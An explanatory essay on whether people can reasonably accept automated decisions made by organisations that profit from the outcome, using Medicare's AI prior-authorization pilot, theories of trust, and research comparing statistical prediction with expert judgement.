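# Trusting automated decisions when the organisation that uses them profits from the outcome

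## Automated decisions and who gains from them

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, or that a human makes by largely following the system's output. Health insurers use such systems to approve or refuse treatment, welfare agencies use them to check benefit claims, and banks use them to grant or refuse loans. A self-driving car continuously makes such decisions about everyone near it. Many of the organisations that use these systems earn more from one outcome than the other, and the person affected can seldom check whether the decision was right. What, if anything, could make it reasonable to accept such a decision?

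### A request for an injection

*Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026) describes Richard Badalamente, an 88-year-old in Washington State with recurrent back pain. Since 2014 he has had steroid injections near his spine, each typically relieving the pain for about two years. His doctor used to give the injection and then bill Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot programme in six states under which doctors either ask a technology company for approval first or risk not being paid.

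Badalamente's doctor sent a request in early February to Virtix Health, the company that handles requests from Washington. Virtix refused it, but eventually approved it after the doctor's office submitted it again, and Badalamente had his injection in late April. By then he had gone from one cane to two, and then to a walker. Virtix earns a percentage of the money it saves Medicare. Its spokesperson told Fu that the company issues decisions within "a few days", and that delays can arise when doctors leave out documents or appeal late.

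Badalamente is the *decision subject*, the person whose treatment, money, liberty or safety the decision affects. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system to decide, whether or not it built it. Here that is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Virtix is the *vendor*, the company that builds or runs the system for the deployer. A *regulator* sets rules for deployers and vendors and can penalise them. CMS is both deployer and regulator in this case, since it hired the vendors and also supervises them. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS had sent critical letters to four of the six vendors within about three months. The doctor makes the request on the patient's behalf and earns a fee if it is approved.

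### Deciding, recommending and sorting

An automated system can make a decision by itself, such as approving a request that no person reviews. It can also recommend a decision and leave final approval to a person, or only sort cases, for instance by moving some files to the top of the pile for human review.

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) says that the pilot's vendors may use artificial intelligence to review requests, but that a human clinician must review every refusal. An official question-and-answer sheet on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, attributes any recommendation against approval to a licensed clinician, "not a machine". *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, describes the clinician as giving a second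 opinion before the vendor refuses a request on the basis of its software. In the county's description a human makes the decision, whereas in KFF's a human confirms what the software has already concluded. Fu's account of the Badalamente case does not make clear how much of the first refusal came from software and how much from a clinician.

Software that only sorts requests can also affect decisions. Cohere Health, the vendor for Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter hostile to the pilot. That may be true, but if software approves the easy requests, a clinician can know before opening a file that the software did not approve it. Patients whose requests go to a clinician also wait longer than those whose requests the software approves.

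The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and European courts have had to decide what counts as such a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her case saw that this could leave her without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one if it made no decision, and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the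 lender draws strongly on it.

That ruling rests largely on the German court's finding, noted in a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Whether a system recommends or decides therefore depends on how often people depart from its output, and the same software might only recommend at a careful bank but decide at a hurried one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a similar approach. Under the draft, a provider cannot make a high-risk system low-risk simply by adding a human to the process. Preparatory software avoids the stricter rules only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how somebody examines the individual case.

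### What makes the stakes high

A bad film recommendation costs an evening. The stakes rise with the severity of the harm, with the difficulty of undoing it, and with the lack of anywhere else to go. Badalamente's injuries were not extreme by the standards of medicine, but he looks after his wife, and the pain got in the way of that. The approval ended his wait without giving back the weeks before it. (After a fatal crash, no later decision repairs anything at all.)

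The freedom to leave ordinarily protects customers against a firm that serves them badly. Mary Langley, a 70-year-old in Oklahoma, thought she had used that freedom. In HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), she explains that she chose to pay more for traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, to avoid depending on private insurers' referrals and refusals. Then the pilot came to her state, and neither patients nor doctors can opt out of it. A doctor may treat a patient without first submitting a request for approval, but the same vendor then reviews the bill before payment, according to the flow chart in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*.

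Patients who can afford it can also get around a refusal by paying for treatment themselves. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle whom Fu also quotes, grew tired of repeated refusals, offered to pay for his injection himself and had it in April. The same refusal that is a nuisance to a patient who can pay is therefore a severe harm to one who cannot, and the medical file does not necessarily show which patients can pay.

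### The two errors

A system that judges claims can refuse a valid one or grant an invalid one. A wrongful refusal hurts the patient most, but it also burdens the doctor with paperwork and lost fees. A wrongful grant costs the payer money, which in Medicare comes from taxpayers and people who pay premiums. It can also hurt the patient, since a useless procedure still carries a risk of complications. The system refuses a claim when the estimated probability that it is valid falls below a refusal threshold. The deployer or vendor chooses this threshold, which determines the balance between the two errors. Unless the system gets better at telling valid claims from invalid ones, reducing one error increases the other.

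Wrongful grants are a real problem. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of what the programme paid. That figure includes payments for which the doctor supplied too little documentation, so it is not an estimate of fraud, and some of those patients will have needed the treatment. Likewise, a vendor that refuses a request because a page is missing may be right that the file is incomplete but still deny treatment the patient needs. A count of errors is therefore of little use unless its source states whether it measures missing documentation or wrong decisions about what patients needed.

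Virtix later approved Badalamente's injection, but that does not establish that the first refusal was an error. PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*, an analysis by a consultancy, notes that epidural injections for back pain are on a list of low-value services from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. That general assessment does not settle the case of a man who reports two years of relief from each injection, but his report does not establish whether the first request included enough evidence to meet Medicare's rules.

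Wrongful refusals are also harder to find than wrongful grants, because a grant leaves a payment that an auditor can trace, while a refused patient may simply give up. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes research by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who found that epidural injections fell by 15.0% in the pilot states relative to the rest of the country. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

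### Prior authorization and the principal–agent problem

The rule that affected Badalamente is *prior authorization*, which requires a payer to approve a treatment in advance to guarantee payment. Private insurers use it routinely. The Congressional Research Service reports that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, made 1.8 such determinations per patient in 2023, compared with 0.01 in the traditional programme. Prior authorization is meant to stop unnecessary treatment before anyone pays for it, and KFF calls it one of the few tools insurers have for controlling use and spending.

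Reviewing care before treatment instead of afterwards mainly changes who waits during a dispute. When Medicare reviews a bill after treatment, the doctor waits for the money, but when a vendor reviews the request beforehand, the patient waits in pain. This burdens patients with valid claims even if the vendor approves every one. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for an epidural. This year he made the journey twice for one injection because the clinic told him on his first visit that he needed approval.

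Medicare has handed the reviewing to somebody else, which creates what economists call a *principal–agent problem*. A principal gives a task to an agent that has its own aims and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. The principal therefore pays for something it can count, and the agent has reason to produce that. Builders, for example, have little reason to hurry if they are paid by the hour, and little reason to spend extra time on the plaster if they are paid a fixed price.

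Medicare wants vendors to refuse wasteful care and approve the rest. Because it cannot re-examine every file, it pays them a *contingency fee*, a payment that depends on the outcome. In this case, the fee is a share of the spending they avert. CMS calculates this share from requests that did not end in a paid claim and adjusts it for timeliness, accuracy and the experience of providers. Hanson notes that a vendor also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. These corrections matter, but each works only if somebody notices that a refusal was wrong.

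The relationships also form a chain in which the public relies on Medicare, Medicare on Virtix, and Virtix on its clinicians and engineers. Badalamente has no contract with Virtix and no say in how it earns its money. The software has no stake in the outcome, but a stake enters its decisions through the people who choose what it predicts and set its threshold.

### Conflict of interest

Under the standard definition, saying that an organisation has a conflict of interest does not accuse it of wrongdoing. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest, such as income, tends to have undue influence on judgement about a primary interest, which is set by a professional's duties (the welfare of a patient, for example). There is usually nothing wrong with the secondary interest itself. Rules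 concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more.

On this account, the conflict lies in the situation and exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. People in such situations tend to ask to be judged by their motives or their decisions. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which draws on Thompson's work, replies that outsiders usually cannot establish motives and would have to pry intolerably to try. It adds that many of the people affected cannot judge the decisions, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred.

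In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, the philosopher Michael Davis argues instead that a conflict of interest makes judgement less reliable, and that the error can go in either direction. An engineer who helps to judge grant proposals that compete with her own may mark them down, or she may try too hard to be fair and mark them up. She cannot know which she is doing. Davis allows that a professional may sometimes proceed despite a conflict if the employer or client has given informed consent and the work will not bring the profession into disrepute. In the case of the injection, CMS wrote the vendors' payment terms and so plainly accepted them, but the patient, who would be harmed by a wrongful refusal, gave no such consent.

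Trying to save money does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Medicare owes care to its patients and prudent spending to the taxpayers who fund it, and the National Academies would class a clash between these duties as a conflict of obligation. Virtix's percentage does create a conflict of interest, because the company's own earnings depend on a judgement it is supposed to make on the merits.

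By the same definition, doctors who are paid for each service also have a conflict, because they gain from treating just as a payer or its vendor gains from refusing. CMS presents the pilot partly as a remedy for this, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The sums can be large. Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on severe or chronic wounds, rose from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, while the number of patients who received them grew only from about 60,900 to 98,000. KFF attributes the growth mainly to prices, which prior authorization does not affect, but government inspectors also reported unusual billing and several instances of fraud. The doctors who protest against the pilot may be right about their patients, but they too have a financial interest, and abolishing the review would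 leave the decision with them.

Other sectors have different pay-offs. A lender mostly loses whether it wrongly approves or wrongly refuses a loan, and it owes an applicant a fair assessment more than loyalty, so the term "conflict of interest" only loosely describes its position. In driving, the "claim" is that it is safe to carry on. The table shows typical arrangements, but individual contracts can reverse them.

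| Sector | Who gains from a wrongful refusal | Who gains from a wrongful grant |
|---|---|---|
| Health coverage | The insurer, which keeps the money, and any vendor on a contingency fee | The doctor or hospital that provides needless treatment |
| Welfare | The agency's budget, and any contractor that earns a share of savings | The claimant who receives money that is not due |
| Credit | Perhaps a rival lender; the one that refuses loses a good customer | The borrower at first; the lender only if it takes its fees early or sells the loan on |
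| Driving | Almost nobody: the car stops needlessly and the passenger loses time | The maker or operator, through more miles and an earlier launch, until there is a crash |
| Investment advice | The adviser, if the suitable product that goes unmentioned pays less commission | The adviser and the seller of the unsuitable product, through fees |

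## Trust, reliance and grounds for trust

A *ground for trust* is a fact that makes it reasonable for the decision subject or the public to accept a decision they cannot check. Philosophers disagree about which facts count, largely because they disagree about what trust is. A conflict of interest weakens the grounds for trust in a different way on each account.

### What trust adds to reliance

*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will perform, without assuming that it has any commitment to you. People can rely on each other in the same way that they rely on alarm clocks. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Baier argues that trust means depending on another's goodwill, and she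 defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People have to accept some vulnerability, because anyone who looks after something for them must be close enough to harm it and have some discretion over how to care for it.

Baier holds that it is rational to trust someone when there is no reason to suspect them of strong motives that conflict with the task. A payment for each refusal is a reason to suspect such motives. Baier thinks trust can survive that suspicion, since the truster may be confident that the other party's better motives will win. But if the other party behaves well only from fear of penalties, the truster is relying on a threat rather than trusting, and a sensible person would leave that party almost no discretion. Medicare's vendors face such a penalty when a patient wins an appeal, but they keep a good deal of discretion, for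 instance over whether a file contains enough evidence.

Baier also proposes a moral test, by which a trust relationship is bad to the extent that one side relies on a quality in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. An insurer that counted on patients giving up after a refusal would fail this test, because patients who learned of it would be more likely to appeal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Trust* reports the objection to Baier that we can trust strangers without presuming that they have any goodwill towards us. We can trust companies in the same way. Few people suppose that their insurer has goodwill towards them, yet they may feel betrayed when it refuses a valid claim. The philosopher Katherine Hawley explains the difference between trust and reliance by the trusted party's commitment rather than their goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia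 of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who eats the leftovers every day relies on the colleague but does not trust him to provide lunch, because he never committed to doing so. An insurance policy is such a commitment, and a conflict of interest leaves it in place but gives the insurer a reason to interpret it narrowly.

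### Shared interests and good odds

Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, bases trust on self-interest. He argues that we trust people because they value their relationship with us, which gives them their own reasons to take our interests seriously. In his words, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". This account fits a corner shop, where the shopkeeper would lose regular customers by cheating them.

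A conflict of interest directly removes Hardin's ground for trust. Patients in the Medicare pilot cannot take their requests to a rival vendor, so a vendor loses little by displeasing them. But it values its relationship with Medicare, so it has more reason to encapsulate Medicare's interests than the patients'. Competition between private insurers may help less than expected, because the customers who need the most expensive treatment are the ones an insurer has the least financial reason to keep.

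The standard counterexample to Hardin is an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. According to this objection, Hardin has described a kind of reliability, not trustworthiness.

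Some accounts treat trust as a judgement about reliability. Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, quoted in *The practice of trust*, equates trusting someone with thinking it probable enough that they will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, to consider cooperating with them. Motives then matter only as evidence about that probability. If a vendor on a percentage fee refused 2% of valid requests and a neutral vendor refused 6%, a patient would do better with the first. But the definition does not distinguish trusting an insurer from relying on an alarm clock. A patient whose insurer withholds money it owes has predicted wrongly and also has a complaint against the insurer, and Gambetta's definition accounts only for the wrong prediction.

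### Placing trust well

Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well, so the aim is to trust the trustworthy and no one else. Investors who lost their savings to Bernard Madoff's fraud trusted too much, while parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they thought it riskier than measles trusted too little. O'Neill writes in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life", although public debate often treats low trust as the problem to solve.

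To place trust well, people need evidence that a party is honest, competent, reliable and well motivated in the matter at hand. A conflict of interest counts against the party's motivation but doesn't settle the other three, since a vendor on a percentage fee may still employ excellent clinicians. It also lowers the value of any evidence the vendor chooses to show. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because deception fails when it is easy to detect. Madoff is a hard case for her advice, because supposedly shrewd professionals entrusted billions to him. If they could not place their trust well, a patient with back pain can hardly do so alone.

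O'Neill recommends looking for indirect evidence, such as audits and professional qualifications, but non-experts must be able to use it. Medical consent forms often fail this test because they protect doctors from liability but patients sign them without understanding them. An organisation that publishes a long technical description of its model may likewise satisfy a rule without helping anyone decide whether to accept an automated refusal.

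### Whether anyone can trust a system

All these accounts began with people. Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that they do not extend to artificial intelligence, against an expert group of the European Commission that had called for trust in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. His argument starts from five features of trust between people:

1. The truster has confidence that the other party will do something.
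2. The truster believes that the other party is competent to do it.
3. The truster is vulnerable to what the other party does.
4. The other party could betray the truster.
5. The truster expects the other party to act out of goodwill or because it ought to.

Ryan grants that AI can satisfy the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but argues that it cannot betray anyone or act from the kind of motive that trust requires, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. AI can satisfy theories of trust that leave out betrayal and motive, but Ryan holds that these theories actually describe reliance. He concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that calling it trustworthy shifts responsibility away from those who build and use it.

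Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Ryan discusses, replies that machines can appear to us as something like social partners and so invite a "quasi trust", whatever they actually are. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. He seems right about the case considered here, since a patient learns nothing about the software's refusals from feeling that it is on her side.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and co-authors keep the word "trust" but define it by a contract instead of a motive. They define trusting a system as believing that it will keep to a particular contract, such as a stated level of accuracy, and accepting the risk that it will not. They consider this trust warranted only if it comes from the system's actual ability to keep the contract, so warranted trust would fall if the system became worse.

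This usefully makes people say what they expect the system to do. But if the deployer chooses the terms and gains from refusals, it has reason to choose terms that are easy to meet. Baier's remarks on Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, show that keeping a contract is not enough to make a party trustworthy. Shylock kept his agreement to the letter but lacked the goodwill and discretion to know when not to insist on it. Similarly, a system could keep to every term of its contract and still refuse a patient's valid request over a missing page.

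In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that someone can justifiably believe the output of a computer simulation whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow, if the process gives correct results most of the time. Evidence for that can come from testing the program against measurements, from its past record and from expert knowledge, so nobody has to understand each step. This is a good reason not to demand a full explanation of every automated decision. The argument applies less well to refusals, because engineers can compare a simulated bridge with a real one, but a refused treatment often leaves no result to compare with the prediction.

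Ryan's opponents can therefore continue to speak of "trust" in systems. Relying on the software still requires evidence about its performance, while questions of motive and commitment concern the deployer and the vendor. A patient may have good evidence about the software but poor evidence about the company that runs it.

### Two insurers with the same model

In a hypothetical case, two health insurers use the same model with the same refusal threshold. In a test on 1,000 past requests, the model decided 950 correctly, wrongly refused 25 and wrongly granted 25. One insurer runs an employer's health plan for a fixed annual fee and neither gains nor loses from a refusal. The other pays for treatment out of its customers' premiums and keeps whatever it does not spend. Each insurer refuses a patient's request. Do the two patients have equal grounds for accepting the refusal?

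If the requests resemble those in the test, there are equal grounds for trusting the model's output at both insurers. They use the same software with the same record, so Durán and Formanek's reasoning applies equally to both. The fixed-fee insurer's choice of the model even slightly strengthens the case for trusting the output at its rival, since it suggests that a company with nothing to gain from refusals also thought the model good enough.

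But patients deal with an insurer for years, and insurers change their systems. Suppose the profiting insurer raises the threshold, so that the 50 errors become 40 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful grants. The insurer can still truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but it now wrongly refuses 15 more patients in every thousand. The fixed-fee insurer could make the same change but would earn nothing by it. A test of the current system is therefore weaker evidence about next year's decisions when the insurer has a reason to move the threshold.

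The test also missed some errors. It may have included few patients with rare conditions, or counted every incomplete file as a correct refusal. Both insurers run the same model, so they start with the same hidden errors, but they have different reasons to look for them. The profiting insurer has to pay for a treatment whenever it discovers a wrongful refusal, and saves money whenever it discovers a wrongful grant. Over time it is likely to become better at finding wrongful grants than wrongful refusals, even if everyone acts honestly.

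Trust also depends on recourse, meaning what a patient can do about a decision she thinks is wrong. The fixed-fee insurer loses little by reversing a refusal, whereas the profiting insurer loses the money it had saved. How a company treats complaints is also evidence of whether it can be trusted. *A Point of View*, a BBC essay on trust, observes that a shop shows confidence in its goods by taking back unwanted ones without questions. An insurer that makes appeals quick and easy shows similar confidence in its refusals, and doing so costs more if it profits from them.

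So the grounds for trust are unequal, though not because the profiting insurer's refusal today is more likely to be wrong. An insurer paid a fixed fee may also decide badly, either because it has nothing at stake and is careless or because it worries that the employer will replace it with a stricter rival.

Someone who holds the pure reliability account can accept all of this, since each difference concerns how the insurers will probably perform. The profiting insurer could also remove most of the differences. It could let an outside body approve every change to the model or threshold, pay doctors chosen by someone else to re-examine a random sample of refusals, and give patients a quick appeal to someone with no stake in the result. Its patients would then have grounds for trust about as good as those of the fixed-fee insurer's patients, and better if the fixed-fee insurer did none of these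 things. They might still dislike depending on a company that gains when it refuses them, much as the women in the example against Hardin would resent their employer. That would be a fair complaint about the relationship, but no longer a reason to think a particular refusal wrong.

### What people say they trust

A company or agency may try to show that its system deserves trust by citing a survey in which people say they trust it. O'Neill compares this to the claim that 50,000 people who buy a biscuit cannot be wrong. In a 2007 British poll she cites, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures measure attitudes to a whole profession and don't help anyone judge a particular doctor. People can also hold these attitudes without evidence, which is why they are so easy for pollsters to measure.

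Research on attitudes to AI has the same weakness. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. They found that stated trust depends on the institution and the setting as well as on the technology. Trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI itself. For example, trust in the healthcare system may carry over to a diagnostic tool that a hospital uses. A respected hospital and a distrusted welfare agency could therefore install the same software and get different survey results. The hospital's reputation may be some evidence of how it will use the software, but it is little evidence of the software's errors.

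In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 777 people in the United States to imagine a decision about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. In each setting, one company made the decision and another had built a system to assess something relevant to it, such as the risk of heart disease for insurance. Participants rated how acceptable they would find a human decision and an automated one, and explained their answers. They significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four settings, and valued human judgement and the ability to consider things that data leave out.

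These answers reveal a good deal about what people want from a decision, but they cannot show that human decision-makers deliver it, because participants judged descriptions rather than the records of real insurers or courts. Bosri and colleagues varied the setting and the trade-offs between accuracy, fairness, privacy and security, but not how the company earned its money, so the study cannot show whether people would notice a conflict of interest or how much it would trouble them.

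Jacovi's idea of warranted trust suggests a better test. Researchers could show people systems with different real error rates, or deployers that treat appeals differently, and check whether reported trust varies with these differences. If people trusted the worse system just as much, their trust would be evidence of good presentation at most. Baier warned in her Tanner Lectures that exploitation can go unnoticed for a long time when it is "bland and friendly", and an insurer with a pleasant app and a high threshold for approving claims could score well in a customer survey.

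Stated distrust is no better as evidence. The parents who feared the vaccine were sincere but wrong, and people who prefer human judgement may also be wrong. Testing that preference requires comparing the errors that people and systems make on the same cases.

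## The argument for delegating decisions to a system

A patient who distrusts an insurer's software might still fare worse with a human reviewer. The usual case for letting systems decide starts from that possibility. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system errs less than the people it replaces.
2. What the system predicts is what the decision should turn on.
3. Its measured performance carries over to real use.
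4. Decision subjects lose no protection that the decision-maker owes them.
5. Delegating the decision to the system is therefore justified.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. For instance, a program could predict better than any doctor which patients will run up large bills and still be a poor guide to who needs treatment.

### Formulas against experts

The evidence for the first premise goes back almost a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried in the 1920s to predict which prisoners would break the terms of their parole. Burgess scored 21 facts about each man as 0 or 1, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added them up. He then compared the totals with two prison psychiatrists' opinions on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. When the formula predicted good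 behaviour, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The formula was therefore at least as accurate as either psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction, even though they could answer "uncertain" and it gave a prediction for everyone. It was still wrong about nearly half the men it marked as likely violators.

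The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes. The rule was seldom worse and often much better. Meehl still thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions.

In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgement. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. A 2006 review of 48 predictions, which Recht also summarises, found that statistical methods did better in 52% of cases and clinicians in 10%, with little difference in the rest. Formulas quite often beat experts and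 otherwise usually match them.

Recht thinks that the result is almost true by definition, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that 100 claims have identical recorded data and that a share *q* of them is valid. Nothing in the data tells these claims apart, so a forecaster has to give them all the same probability *p*. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises each forecast by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a valid claim and 0 for an invalid one. The average penalty is

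*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If 80 of the claims are valid, the best forecast is 0.8, with an average penalty of 0.16. An expert who felt sure of all 100 would score 0.20. The best possible forecast is just a frequency, and counting past cases is a good way to estimate a frequency as long as the future resembles the past.

An expert can beat the table only by knowing something that is not in the data. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A person who hears about the leg will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table will still give 90%. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things. He proposed keeping a record of the times an expert claims to have spotted an exception, and ignoring the expert if that record turns out worse than the table's.

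Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. They do, but a patient who does not know which reviewer will open her file also has reason to want the lowest average error. The broken-leg problem, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the system lacks, matters more in practice. A doctor who has examined a patient knows things that the form leaves out, but an insurer's reviewer often sees only the form and so has no such advantage over software.

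### The bail study

The best-known modern test used data from bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department digest from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, summarises the study by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors. They trained an algorithm on cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict who would fail to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The algorithm used information that judges had at the hearing, such as the current charge and criminal record, but not race, ethnicity or gender.

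Nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. One of the researchers' solutions used the fact that some judges release many more people than others with similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm pick the riskiest ones to jail until it was as strict as a harsher judge, and compared its results with that judge's. In a broader simulation, they assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The algorithm then cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. These reductions would be smaller if the judges had good reasons, not recorded in the files, for jailing people.

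Other research suggests that judges' private reasons often aren't good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a more cautious estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. His estimate counts judges who misread risk, whereas the 90% figure is based on comparing overrides with what the algorithm would have done.

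Not every system beats people, however. In one experiment, COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was no more accurate than volunteers with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which used 137.

All this evidence concerns formulas and fairly simple learning algorithms, and most of it concerns outcomes that anyone can check later, such as whether a defendant came to court. It is little help in predicting how a current language model would compare with a nurse in judging a request for treatment. Treatment requests also have no obvious correct answers to check decisions against. If researchers treat past human decisions as correct, the software cannot score higher than the people who made them. In a fairer test, the software and the usual reviewers would decide the same requests, and independent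 clinicians would judge every request without knowing who had decided what.

A lower overall error rate could still be misleading, because a system can make fewer errors than people and yet wrongly refuse more patients if its threshold for approval is high enough.

### What the decision should turn on

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case against the second premise in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and examined eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and tools for lending, hiring and life insurance. They raise seven objections to these systems, two of which concern what a system predicts.

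Systems usually predict a stand-in for what matters. ImpactPro, a product of the health company Optum, was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs for a special care programme, but it predicted their healthcare costs. Some people cost little because they have poor access to care, so their costs understate their needs. Similarly, a tool that predicts arrests does not predict crime, because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Predicting costs or arrests more accurately would not fix either problem.

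Even a good prediction may not tell anyone what to do. A college may correctly predict that a student will leave, but tutoring will not help if she is leaving because her family is moving. The decision can also change the outcome. Setting higher bail because a defendant seems risky can make reoffending more likely. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* describes predictions of unemployment that help cause it, and predictions of low risk in pneumonia patients that mislead the staff who decide how urgently to treat them. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned asthma patients were less likely to return to hospital, which was true because doctors had tended to put them in intensive care. A hospital that gave them less care because of this prediction would have removed the cause of their good results.

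Kleinberg and co-authors had an answer to this second objection. They argue that many policy problems require only a forecast, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a single real problem of this kind. That seems too strong for the choice in the bail study, since a jailed defendant cannot skip court, and a prediction of whether he would skip it if released therefore bears directly on whether to jail him. But the algorithm in the study could choose only between release and detention, not whether to set bail or how high. A court could also help defendants to turn up.

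The case for prediction also depends on whether it works better than simpler policies. Wang and colleagues discuss work by Johnson and Zhang, who prefer prediction to bureaucratic categories because agencies rarely test whether their categories work and interest groups can lobby to be included in them. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but note that agencies could test their rules and that formulas simple enough to work out by hand often perform as well as machine learning. A rule that everyone can read also lets people plan. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and co-authors in which an agency can direct aid to individuals or to whole units, such as districts. Targeting individuals does better only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. If need is concentrated in a few districts, an agency may do more good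 by helping everyone there than by predicting who will struggle.

A prediction does not settle what someone is entitled to. Suppose 100 patients send in requests with identical recorded data, and 30 of them meet the insurer's rule for the treatment. A system that refuses all 100 will be right 70 times, and no decision based on those data alone could be right more often. Yet the system denies 30 people what the policy promises them. Each of the 30 has a claim because of facts about her own body, and she keeps it even though the other 70 have none.

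Human reviewers also work with incomplete evidence, and courts convict and award damages without certainty, so using probabilities is not objectionable in itself. The objection is that an insurer that can't decide a claim from the file could ask for the scan or examination that would show whether the claim is valid. Refusing a claim based on how often similar claims are invalid is harder to excuse when the claimant's entitlement is stronger and the missing evidence costs less to obtain. Loans are different because an applicant usually has no prior right to one. A lender can more reasonably decline an applicant because people with similar finances often default, although it still owes the applicant fair treatment.

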